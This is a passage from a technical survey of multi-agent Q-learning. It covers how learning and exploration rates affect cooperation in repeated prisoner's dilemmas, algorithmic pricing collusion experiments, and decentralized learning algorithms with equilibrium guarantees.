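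Meylahn and Schäfer tried learning rates and exploration rates from 0.01 to 0.20 and discount factors from 0.65 to 0.85. Runs with small rates failed, and the players in them could stay near their starting strategies for the whole simulation. For a given discount factor, the lowest sufficient exploration rate was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. They therefore used only rates of 0.1 or more in the main test. Three of those combinations were still borderline at high discount factors: 0.1 for both rates, and 0.1 for either rate with 0.15 for the other.

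The main test covered 13,680 settings, every combination of three learning rates, three exploration rates, four discount factors, 20 values of P and 19 values of R. Each setting had ten runs of 200 million rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer tracked the three equilibria and two other strategy pairs that often appeared. In one, both players always cooperate. In the other, both cooperate only after mutual defection, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting together. On average, the players used one of these five pairs 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the rates. Grim trigger almost never appeared.

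A setting counted as cooperative if the players spent more than half of their time in the five pairs on win-stay, lose-shift or one of the two extra pairs. The formula's predictions had macro F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95. Macro F1 is the average of one score for cooperation and one for defection. The score for cooperation combines the share of settings predicted to be cooperative that really were with the share of cooperative settings that the formula identified, and the score for defection is calculated the same way. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting the same outcome would score at most 0.5. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score.

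The result depends on what counts as cooperation:

| A setting counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| Both players defect in less than half of the rounds | about 0.95 |
| Both players cooperate in at least half of the rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Both cooperate more than half as often as two win-stay, lose-shift players would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Near and above the boundary, only one player cooperates in a considerable share of rounds, and each player is the lone cooperator about equally often. The formula therefore predicts the end of mutual defection much better than the start of steady mutual cooperation.

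The formula also became less accurate at high discount factors and at low rates. Its score was 0.849 with both rates at 0.05 and 0.819 with both at 0.025. At 0.05, it missed about a third of the settings in one of the two classes. These results do not show that the formula is wrong at low rates, because the simulations had not reached their long-run behavior after 200 million rounds.

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022), an earlier study of ε-greedy learners in the prisoner's dilemma, also linked cooperation to the randomness of learning. In both studies, random fluctuations matter because they can move the players from one equilibrium to another.

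### Cooperation without memory

Win-stay, lose-shift requires a player to remember the last round. A player without memory has only two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Its move cannot depend on what the partner did, so it cannot reward or punish the partner, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Such players can still cooperate for long periods.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. If both invest, each gets 2g. If neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other gets 2 + g. Keeping the money always pays 2 − g more than investing, but both players get more if both invest than if neither does, so this is a prisoner's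 dilemma with investing as cooperation.

Like Leslie and Collins, they replaced the noisy updates with a differential equation, here by letting a constant learning rate go to zero while the exploration rate stays fixed. The learners' paths approach the equation's solution over any finite stretch of learning time. For players who start with identical Q-values, Banchio and Mantegazza solved the equation completely. If

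ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

there are two possible outcomes, and the starting values determine which one the players reach. In one, both players defect apart from exploration. In the other, their estimates for the two actions are equal and they keep switching between cooperating and defecting. Above this exploration rate, only defection remains.

| g | Gain from defecting | Highest exploration rate that allows cooperation | Share of time cooperating at ε = 0.1 |
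|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

The shares are for players who have reached the cooperative outcome and leave out exploratory moves. They do not depend on the discount factor.

Banchio and Mantegazza also simulated 100,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.05, ε = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and initial Q-values above the highest possible values. The players learned to defect only when g was low. Otherwise they mostly cooperated, with occasional short breakdowns in cooperation, and the share of cooperation was close to the formula's. Players who start with different Q-values can follow chaotic paths, but these stay near a similar point where the two estimates are equal.

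### Spontaneous coupling

The players cooperate because each player updates its two estimates at very different speeds. With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and, for simplicity, a discount factor of 0, both of a player's estimates are close to 3.51 in the cooperative outcome.

1. Both players prefer to cooperate. About once in 20 rounds, a player defects by exploring and earns 3.71 on average, which raises its estimate for defecting by about 0.01. After several such rounds, that estimate is higher than the one for cooperating.
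2. This player starts to defect regularly. The partner now earns only 1.8 from cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating falls by more than 0.08 per round and it soon defects as well.
3. When both defect, they earn 2 each. Each such round lowers the estimate for defecting by about 0.07, as much as seven exploratory defections raised it.
4. During this time, the players cooperate only by exploring. Their estimates for cooperating therefore barely change and stay close to the value of cooperating with a cooperator. The estimates for defecting soon fall below them, and both players go back to cooperating at almost the same time.

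The seven exploratory defections take about 140 rounds to accumulate and a single round of mutual defection cancels them, so the players cooperate about 99% of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but their estimates become linked because each player's payoffs depend on the other's action. They compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and rarely observe what happens when only one of them changes its action.

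This also explains why more exploration helps the players learn to defect. A player who explores more while both are defecting learns sooner that cooperating against a defector gives a payoff of only 1.8.

The effect disappears if a player updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed. Suppose that after every round the player works out what the other action would have earned against the same move by the partner, and updates both estimates. The discounted term, γ times the highest estimate, is the same in both updates and cancels out of their difference. The difference then follows

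d(Q_D − Q_C)/dt = α × [ (2 − g) − (Q_D − Q_C) ]

where Q_D and Q_C are the estimates for defecting and cooperating. It converges to 2 − g, which is positive, so the player ends up preferring to defect, whatever the partner does.

Banchio and Mantegazza proved a general version. In any game where a player has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), that player learns it if its update speeds are equal and all the other players keep trying every action. The others can use different algorithms. But the learner must be able to calculate the payoffs of actions it did not take, which an independent learner usually cannot do. Choosing actions uniformly at random would also equalize the speeds, but the player would never use what it had learned.

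### When exploration fades away

A second group of results keeps the learning rate fixed and studies what happens as the exploration rate approaches zero. The main concept is stochastic stability, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. A state here is both players' full set of Q-values. For a fixed exploration rate, the learners spend some long-run share of their time in each state, and a state is stochastically stable if its share does not go to zero as the exploration rate does. The analysis assumes that the Q-values are rounded to a finite grid, as they are in a computer, which guarantees that these shares exist.

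*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) studies Q-learners without memory. The working paper, Dolgopolov (2021), analyzes a version without discounting. Without exploration, the players always end up repeating either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. With ε-greedy exploration, only mutual defection is stochastically stable, at any learning rate.

The proof compares how many players must explore in the same round to leave cooperation and to leave defection. From any cooperative state, a sequence of steps leads to mutual defection without ever needing both players to explore in the same round. Once both players have learned that defecting yields P and that cooperating against a defector yields S, a single player who explores learns nothing new, so leaving defection requires both to cooperate by accident in the same round. The probability of one player exploring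 is proportional to ε and that of both is proportional to ε², so as ε shrinks, leaving defection becomes far rarer than leaving cooperation.

With softmax exploration, the outcome depends on the learning rate, because a player is less likely to explore an action whose Q-value is much lower. For two identical learners with R = 1, P = 0.2 and S = 0, Dolgopolov's formula gives cooperation in the limit at a learning rate of 0.1 and defection at 0.05. To leave mutual defection, the players need to cooperate by accident three times in a row at the higher rate and five times at the lower. For any payoffs, a low enough learning rate leads to defection.

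*On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) extends the ε-greedy result to any discount factor and to a larger class of games with a unique strict equilibrium, including some pricing games and auctions. In all of these games, the only stochastically stable state is the one in which both players have learned the strict equilibrium. Xu and Zhao conclude that cooperation between learners without memory results from insufficient learning, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza regard it as a form of collusion.

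Reaching the equilibrium can take an extremely long time. Xu and Zhao measured this time in units of 1/ε, the average number of rounds between a player's explorations, and found that it grows very steeply with the discount factor γ. With g = 1.4 and γ = 0.99, the estimates are near 280 when both players cooperate and near 200 when both defect, but the estimates for the two actions differ by only 0.6 in the defecting state. The estimates must therefore fall a long way before defection is secure. Exploration can reverse this fall. The update adds γ times the player's highest estimate to the reward, so a low estimate can rise even after a poor reward.

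Xu and Zhao describe the path to equilibrium as a random walk, in which some explorations move the players closer and others further away. The time to reach equilibrium grows in proportion to the distance if forward steps are more common, and exponentially if backward steps are more common. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1.6, a higher discount factor lengthened this time modestly at a learning rate of 0.05 but sharply at 0.15, where backward steps became more common than forward ones.

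### Which rate goes to zero first

The two sets of theorems are consistent because they take the limits in different orders. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate go to zero at a fixed exploration rate, then follow the resulting equation over arbitrarily long times. Xu and Zhao, like Dolgopolov, fix the learning rate, let time go to infinity, and only then let the exploration rate go to zero.

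A learner's memory covers roughly the last 1/α updates, and the number of explorations that occur in that many rounds shows the difference:

| Analysis | Learning rate | Exploration rate | Explorations per player in 1/α rounds | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Mantegazza, no memory of past moves | goes to 0 | fixed | goes to infinity | Cooperative cycles or defection, depending on the start |
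| Xu and Zhao, no memory of past moves | fixed | goes to 0 after infinite time | goes to 0 | Defection |
| Meylahn and Schäfer, one round of memory | fixed, 0.1 to 0.2 | fixed, 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 2 | Depends on payoffs, discount factor and ε |

In the limit of tiny updates, the random effects of exploration average out, so two players with identical estimates stay identical forever. In a real run with a positive learning rate, one player may by chance explore more often than the other, and their estimates drift apart. Xu and Zhao's proof depends on this asymmetry. Near-symmetry can last a long time, but once the players reach mutual defection, they rarely leave it. The differential equation cannot describe such chance escapes from cooperation because its theorem covers only finite stretches of learning time.

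In Xu and Zhao's simulations, cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 at a learning rate of 0.05 reduced cooperation for values of g up to 1.6, although the equation implies that less exploration should increase it. When they also cut the learning rate to 0.005, cooperation became even harder to sustain and appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more. The simulations ran for a billion rounds at the higher learning rate and ten billion at the lower one.

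This is weaker evidence against the equation than it seems, because the equation assumes that many explorations fall within one memory length. Even a learning rate of 0.005 is 500 times an exploration rate of 0.00001, so each player explored only about once in every 500 memory lengths. A third comparison is stronger evidence against the equation because it used the original rates of 0.05 and 0.1. Cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced cooperation for values of g up to 1.6, although the equation predicts no effect.

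Neither limit determines the long-run behavior of memoryless learners with these ordinary constant rates. They could stay in cooperative cycles for a very long time and still spend most of an infinite run defecting. Their long-run behavior depends on how long they take to leave each state by chance, and neither theorem gives that time for a particular pair of rates.

Xu and Zhao's theorem also leaves open what happens when players remember the last round, because win-stay, lose-shift can then make cooperation an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts that less exploration helps these players cooperate. But it measures stability by the gap between Q-values, whereas stochastic stability counts how many exploratory moves a change requires, and the two measures need not agree when exploration is very rare. Testing this by simulation would be difficult, since 200 million rounds were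 already too few with both rates at 0.05.

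## Pricing algorithms and the effect of switching exploration off

Two Q-learners with constant learning and exploration rates keep changing their strategies forever, so a simulation has no natural stopping point. Economists who study whether pricing algorithms learn to overcharge often avoid this by letting the exploration rate fall to zero while keeping the learning rate constant. The strategies then stop changing, so researchers can examine them. But the exploration schedule can determine whether the algorithms end up with high prices.

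### The experiment that started the debate

Economists call high prices collusion only if the firms also use strategies that reward high prices and punish price cuts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether Q-learners develop such strategies by trial and error.

In their main setting, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period they set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

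e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, with a profit of 0.223 each. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each product. The firms choose among 15 prices, from just below the first of these levels to just above the second. A firm's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95.

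Calvano and colleagues held the learning rate constant within each run and tried 100 values between 0.025 and 0.25. The exploration rate in period t was e^(−βt), where β sets the speed of decay. With β = 0.00001, the middle of their range, the firms priced at random at first, explored with probability 37% in period 100,000, and almost never explored after a million periods. A run ended when neither firm's best-rated price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, or once it reached a billion periods. Nearly all runs ended by the first rule, after 400,000 to several million periods.

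The main result is the profit gain:

(average profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

The profit gain is 0% at the competitive outcome and 100% at the monopoly outcome. Averaged over 1,000 runs per setting, it was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration decay speed. In a test of what sustained these profits, one firm was forced to cut its price for a single period. On average, the other firm then cut its own price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the firms had no memory, and so could not punish each other, the profit gain was small.

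### What "convergence" means when exploration stops

Calvano and colleagues state that no general convergence theorem covers Q-learning in games. They could not know in advance whether their algorithms would converge, or whether the result would be an equilibrium, so they checked each run afterwards.

Their design breaks all three premises of the Q-learning theorem because the learning rate is constant, the rival's behavior changes, and exploration ends. With β = 0.00001, a firm makes only about 100,000 random choices in an infinite run. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), in an earlier working paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, described the schedule as greedy in the limit with infinite exploration, but only the first part of that description is correct because the exploration is finite.

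At that decay speed and a learning rate of 0.125, the average run ended after 850,000 periods. By then, the exploration rate was about 0.02%, so "convergence" here means that the firms have almost stopped experimenting. Each firm had made about 35 random choices in the last 100,000 periods and would have made about 20 more if the run had continued forever. With a constant exploration rate of 0.1, each firm would make 10,000 random choices over the same number of periods, and the run would probably never meet the stopping rule.

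The constant learning rate does not prevent this. Demand is not random, so once the random choices stop, no noise is left to move the estimates. If both firms then charge constant prices, each updates a single entry in its table. The other 3,374 entries keep the values they had when the rival was still experimenting, and the firm may never again try a price that looked bad then.

However, the strategies often froze at or near best responses. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, with a learning rate of 0.15 and β = 0.000004, both firms were playing best responses along their actual price path in about half of the runs. On average, firms lost only 0.2% of their discounted profit by not playing a best response. But this check holds the rival's strategy fixed and assumes that neither firm explores, so it cannot show that the strategies would survive if both firms kept exploring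 and learning.

### The same market with different schedules

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.368, R = 0.338, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118, in which charging the high price means cooperating. They kept the discount factor of 0.95 and the learning rate of 0.15. The possible equilibria are again mutual defection, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, but the last two exist only when the firms explore little enough. Grim trigger requires an exploration rate below 0.515, and win-stay, lose-shift one below 0.292.

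A decaying schedule passes through these thresholds one after the other, and the firms then have to learn the new equilibrium before exploration runs out:

| Decay speed β | Random choices per firm in an infinite run | Period in which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs that end in grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,231 | 16% |
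| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

In one set of 1,000 runs with β = 0.0001, about 53% ended in strategy pairs that were not an equilibrium, yet both firms charged the high price in about 75% of periods. Many of the high prices therefore did not come from equilibrium strategies.

den Boer and colleagues also kept the exploration rate constant at 0.1, with everything else unchanged, and found substantially less collusion over 80,000 periods. Such a run is too short to show the long-run behavior, but Meylahn and Schäfer's formula points the same way. For these payoffs, its critical discount factor is 1.18 even when exploration is very rare, and 1.56 at ε = 0.1. Both are above 1, so the formula predicts that mutual defection dominates at any discount factor. The high prices in the two-price market seem to depend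 on the firms' ceasing to explore.

Exploring for longer before stopping is different from exploring forever. In the table, slower decay led to more collusive equilibria. Calvano and colleagues likewise found that the profit gain tended to be largest with slow decay and a low learning rate, although it fell again when either rate was too low.

Other critics attribute high prices to too little exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated independent learners that trade electricity using batteries and know only past market prices and their own payoffs. The learners soon behaved as if they were colluding, and Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could be the cause. They argue that a regulator could correct this by intervening while the algorithms learn. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov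 (2024) report that more thorough exploration can make such algorithms more competitive, and that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

One of Calvano and colleagues' own experiments also shows how much the algorithms' way of exploring can contribute to high prices. They set every initial Q-value to the same high number and switched random exploration off. When a firm first tries a price, it earns less than the initial Q-value predicted, so that price's Q-value falls and the firm tries another. Firms that explored only in this way learned to collude almost perfectly.

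### Learners that do not know they have a rival

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, removed memory altogether. Their firms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high and a low price, and each sees only its own prices and profits. A firm estimates the value of a price by its average profit so far, which amounts to a learning rate of 1/n for the nth try of that price. Collusion here means that, from some point on, both firms always rate the high price above the low one. Whether this happens depends on how the firms explore:

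- With a constant exploration rate, the firms never collude in the long run. Their random choices are independent, so each firm eventually learns that the low price pays more whatever the other does.
- With an exploration rate that shrinks by a fixed percentage per round, some pairs collude and others compete. Collusion is more common when undercutting the rival gains little.
- With identical deterministic rules, such as the upper confidence bound method, the firms always collude. If they also break ties in the same way, they make the same choice in every round, so they only ever compare both charging the high price with both charging the low one.

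The first result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose memoryless learners could cooperate indefinitely at a constant exploration rate. The learning rates probably explain the difference. Banchio and Mantegazza's learners use the same constant rate for both actions, so they update a rarely tried action much more slowly. When learners use averages instead, a price that a firm chooses in 5% of rounds has a learning rate about 20 times that of a price chosen every time, which makes up for the rarer updates. Douglas and colleagues' theorem therefore does not show that constant exploration prevents collusion when the learning rate is also constant.

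Constant exploration causes regret in a fixed environment, so a firm has a reason to avoid it. The exploration schedules that look best for a single firm can produce high prices when two firms use them.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found, according to den Boer and colleagues, that prices became competitive when the algorithms also calculated what the prices they had not chosen would have earned and updated the Q-values for those prices. This agrees with Banchio and Mantegazza's result that updating all actions at the same speed removes spontaneous coupling. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues argued that the collusion in the Asker group's simulations was spurious and came from the group's way of exploring combined with high initial Q-values.

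### Time scales and shared settings

If firms changed their prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take eight years. den Boer and colleagues compare the length of the runs with the firms' objective, which is total discounted profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits earned after period 165 add less than 0.1% to that total, and the algorithms price almost entirely at random during the first 165 periods.

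Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive level. Two firms that choose among them at random earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of about 50%. If the prices were spread evenly around the competitive one, random pricing would earn them 22% less than the equilibrium profit. The profit gains of 70% to 90% reported by Calvano and colleagues, who measure profit only after the strategies have stabilized, exclude the early phase of random pricing.

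The 165-period limit depends on the discount factor, and 0.95 is very low when periods last minutes. With an interest rate of 3.7% a year and daily price changes, the discount factor would be 0.9999 and the limit about 84,500 periods. With price changes every five minutes, the limit would be more than 20 million periods, which is longer than most of the runs. But in the two-price market, the share of runs that reached collusive equilibria fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even when exploration decayed ten times more slowly.

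The two firms in these simulations also use the same algorithm, start at the same moment, and share the same learning rate, decay schedule, price list and method of setting initial Q-values. A firm would need to know its profit at every combination of prices to calculate those initial values. To test whether a firm would choose this algorithm, den Boer and colleagues let it compete with Exp3, a standard method that makes prices with higher estimated total rewards exponentially more likely. The table shows how much of the gap between equilibrium and monopoly profit a firm captured over the first 84,500 periods, in total discounted profit at a discount factor of 0.9999:

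| The firm uses | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

A firm does better with Exp3 whether its rival uses Exp3 or Q-learning, but both firms earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3, so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. The Q-learner's exploration rate was still 71% at the end of this test, so the test mostly measures how Exp3 performs against a rival that prices at random. It gives little evidence about Q-learners that have finished training, which Calvano and colleagues found hard to exploit.

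The *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that so much shared design among firms' pricing algorithms would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. It concludes that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be very suspicious of these algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude.

### Pricing systems in real markets

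Demand and costs change in real markets, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) concludes that sellers need software that keeps adapting. In their working paper, Calvano and colleagues defend training algorithms in advance as long as the economic environment stays the same, but they expect that some learning must take place in the market if it changes.

Some of their published tests included changing market conditions. Random one-period demand shocks lowered the profit gain from 85% to between 70% and 80%, depending on their size. When a competitor entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, the gain fell below 60%, and fewer than 10% of the runs ended in equilibrium play. These tests kept the decaying exploration schedule, and the researchers did not study lasting changes in a single firm's demand or costs.

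In another test, they matched each trained algorithm with a new partner and switched exploration off. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. The constant learning rate makes this recovery possible, because the estimates for prices that are no longer profitable fall and the algorithm switches to other prices. But without exploration it cannot discover that a price with a low estimate has become profitable, for example after a rise in demand. According to den Boer and colleagues, Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found in 2022 that collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to a different market.

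Keeping exploration on may not restore competition either. In *Spontaneous Coupling of Q-Learning Algorithms in Equilibrium*, Conjeaud (2023) models two firms that each choose a constant exploration rate before their memoryless Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma. Every equilibrium of that choice involves some cooperation. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) compares learning algorithms with people in the same simulated market. Outcomes varied greatly when algorithms competed with people, because people responded to the algorithms in different ways.

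Prices rose in German gasoline markets with two competitors once both used pricing algorithms, according to a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues that Douglas and colleagues cite. Researchers cannot tell from such field data whether the algorithms learned to punish price cuts or stopped exploring too early, because firms seldom disclose how their software works.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a suspected firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. The test would have to use the firm's actual exploration schedule, because in the two-price market a constant exploration rate of 0.1 and a decaying one led to very different amounts of collusion.

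## Algorithms for games that use constant learning rates and keep a guarantee

In a few algorithms for games, the agents provably reach an equilibrium, or stay close to one most of the time, even though each agent's learning changes the other agents' environment. These algorithms slow down one part of the learning so that another part faces a nearly fixed environment for long enough to learn it. The most direct way is to keep the agents' policies fixed during that time. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, so results for a single learner apply, including the error bounds for constant learning rates.

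### Exploration phases

Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this idea in 2006 for repeated games without states. In their method, regret testing, each player keeps one strategy for a long period and occasionally tries other actions. The player changes strategy only if these trials show that it could have earned noticeably more.

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, adapted the method to games with several states, where the agents' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. The agents are independent learners that see the state but need not know that other agents exist. The algorithm divides time into exploration phases that end at times agreed in advance. During a phase, each agent updates its Q-values while following one deterministic policy, except for random choices at a constant exploration rate ε. Agents may change their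 policies only at the end of a phase. The learning rates meet the Robbins–Monro conditions but restart in each phase.

For example, in the stag hunt from the section on several learners, suppose ε = 0.02, so a hunter departs from its policy 1% of the time. The first hunter's policy is stag and the second's is hare. During the phase, the first hunter learns that stag is worth 110 × 0.01 − 100 = −98.9, and the second learns that it is worth 110 × 0.99 − 100 = 8.9. Hare is worth 5 to both. These values stay correct for the whole phase. When the phase ends, the first hunter has reason to switch to hare and the second to stag. If both switch, their policies still differ, and they could keep swapping forever.

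The algorithm prevents this with inertia, a fixed probability that an agent keeps its policy even though another looks better. With an inertia of 0.5, exactly one hunter switches with probability 0.5 in each phase. Play then reaches an equilibrium, with both hunting hare if the first hunter switched and both hunting stag if the second did. Reaching an equilibrium takes two phases on average.

### Weakly acyclic games

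The guarantee covers weakly acyclic games. The definition uses a graph with a node for every combination of the agents' deterministic policies and an arrow wherever a single agent can improve by switching to a best response to the others' policies. Equilibria are the nodes with no outgoing arrows. A game is weakly acyclic if a path of arrows leads from every node to an equilibrium, though the graph may still contain cycles.

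The stag hunt and the single-round prisoner's dilemma are weakly acyclic. So is any game in which all agents receive the same rewards and discount them equally, because every such switch raises the shared value, so the path can never return to an earlier node. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because its four action combinations form one cycle and none is an equilibrium.

Arslan and Yüksel also designed a version for a larger class of games, in which the path may use any switch that improves an agent's results, not just a switch to a best response. At the end of each phase, the agent compares its current policy with one randomly chosen alternative. This lets the agent leave some cycles of best responses, but it must keep two Q-tables instead of one.

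For both versions, the strength of the guarantee depends on the length of the phases:

| Length of the phases | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Always above some finite minimum | After enough phases, the policies form an equilibrium with any chosen probability below 1 |
| Growing without limit | The probability that the policies form an equilibrium goes to 1 |
| Growing fast enough | With probability one, the policies settle on one equilibrium |

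Almost-sure convergence requires ever longer phases because every phase has some chance of misleading an agent. With phases of fixed length, this chance does not shrink, so the agents can keep leaving an equilibrium. If the phases grow fast enough, the chances have a finite sum, and with probability one only finitely many phases are misleading.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the first algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. A signal reported whether both players had cooperated in the previous round, and was wrong 30% of the time. The game has two equilibria: always defecting, and cooperating only when the signal reports mutual cooperation. Arslan and Yüksel ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting points, with ε = 0.1 and an inertia of 0.5.

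| Steps per phase | Share of updates at which the policies formed an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |

With 10 steps per phase, a player has a 60% chance of never trying its disfavored action during a phase, so it often judges its policy on old or missing evidence. The figures count both equilibria together, and the theorem does not determine which one the players reach, so it does not guarantee that they will cooperate.

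### Dropping the agreed timetable

Agents that different people set up separately may have no way to agree on when to change their policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore let each agent choose its own phase lengths, and replaced the shrinking learning rates with constant ones. Each agent runs the following algorithm:

1. Choose a starting policy and starting Q-values arbitrarily. Set the phase lengths, an exploration rate ε, a learning rate α, an inertia and a tolerance d.
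2. At each step of a phase, take the policy's action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, pick an action uniformly at random.
3. Correct the Q-value of that state and action with the usual Q-learning update, at the constant rate α.
4. At the end of the phase, list every deterministic policy whose action in each state has a Q-value within d of the highest one.
5. If the current policy is on the list, keep it.
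6. If it is not, keep it anyway with a probability equal to the inertia. Otherwise, pick a policy from the list at random.
7. Start the next phase with the current Q-values.

Without a timetable, one agent may change its policy in the middle of another's phase. Suppose a hunter is 10,000 steps into a 15,000-step phase when its partner changes policy. With a learning rate of 1/n, counted from the start of the phase, the hunter's estimates at the end would give two thirds of the weight to its partner's old policy. With a constant rate of 0.08, a disfavored action that the hunter tries in 2.5% of steps gets about 125 more updates before the phase ends, which cuts the old evidence's weight to about 0.003%.

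Yongacoglu and colleagues call the constant rate critical for dropping the timetable. They argue that shrinking rates may correct outdated estimates too slowly, but do not prove that every shrinking schedule fails. In this example, the rate of 1/n^0.51 from Arslan and Yüksel's simulation would leave the old evidence with a weight of only about 0.1%. The advantage of a constant rate is that the time needed to forget old evidence does not depend on when the partner changes its policy.

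Inertia also matters more without a timetable. Because each agent often keeps its policy for several phases in a row, the others may stay still while one agent learns and switches. In 2009, Jason Marden and colleagues suggested, for games without states, that inertia could replace the timetable. They argued this informally and did not establish how quickly agents correct outdated estimates. They also did not compare the chance of reaching an equilibrium with the chance of leaving it, although inertia affects both.

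### The guarantee with constant rates

The theorem of Yongacoglu and colleagues applies to weakly acyclic games in which the agents together can reach every state from every other. For any failure probability p > 0, if all learning rates are small enough, and all phases are long enough for those learning rates, then at every sufficiently late step the agents' policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p. (The paper writes ε for p, but this ε is not the exploration rate.) The longest phase may be at most R times as long as the shortest, because agents that change their policies often would keep disturbing an agent with long phases. The required phase length depends on R.

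This guarantee bounds the probability of being at equilibrium at each late step separately, so the agents may still leave an equilibrium and come back. It also implies that over a long run they spend, on average, at least about a 1 − p share of the time at equilibrium. Longer phases gave almost-sure convergence with shrinking rates, but they cannot do so here because a constant learning rate leaves an error floor.

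The proof first shows that there are regular periods in which no agent changes its policy. If every phase lasts at least T steps, each agent changes its policy at most once in any T steps. With N agents, the changes therefore come in clusters, and each cluster is followed by at least T/N steps without a change. During these steps each agent faces a fixed environment, so the proof can use Beck and Srikant's error bound for constant learning rates. Meylahn and Schäfer's proof uses the same bound, but their players keep the same pair of strategies for long enough only by chance.

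The proof then compares the agents' chance of reaching an equilibrium with their chance of leaving one. Agents outside an equilibrium have some minimum chance of reaching one within a certain number of clusters, and this chance depends on the inertia, the number of policies and R. They leave an equilibrium only if an estimate is badly wrong at the end of a phase. Smaller learning rates and longer phases reduce the chance of leaving an equilibrium but not the minimum chance of reaching one, so the agents spend nearly all their time at equilibrium.

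In the stag hunt, a single lapse by the partner was enough to end cooperation on stag for ordinary ε-greedy learners with α = 0.1. The new algorithm makes this rare, because a lapse matters only if the hunter's estimates are still distorted when a phase ends. With a tolerance of 2.5, the hunter keeps stag on its list as long as its estimate for stag is above 2.5. Four joint hunts after a lapse bring the estimate back above 2.5, so only a lapse in the last four rounds of a phase can remove stag from the list. At ε = 0.02, the probability of such a lapse is about 4% per phase, however long the phase is. With α below about 0.068, a single lapse is never enough to remove stag.

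Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a two-player game with two states and two actions. In the low-cost state, the players should choose the same action. In the high-cost state, choosing the same action gives a lower immediate cost, but choosing different actions is better in the long run because it usually leads back to the low-cost state. If both players try to correct a mistake at the same time, they can end up in a cycle. The simulation used 500 independent runs, α = 0.08, ε = 0.05, an inertia of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.8. Each player drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps.

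| Step | Share of runs at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

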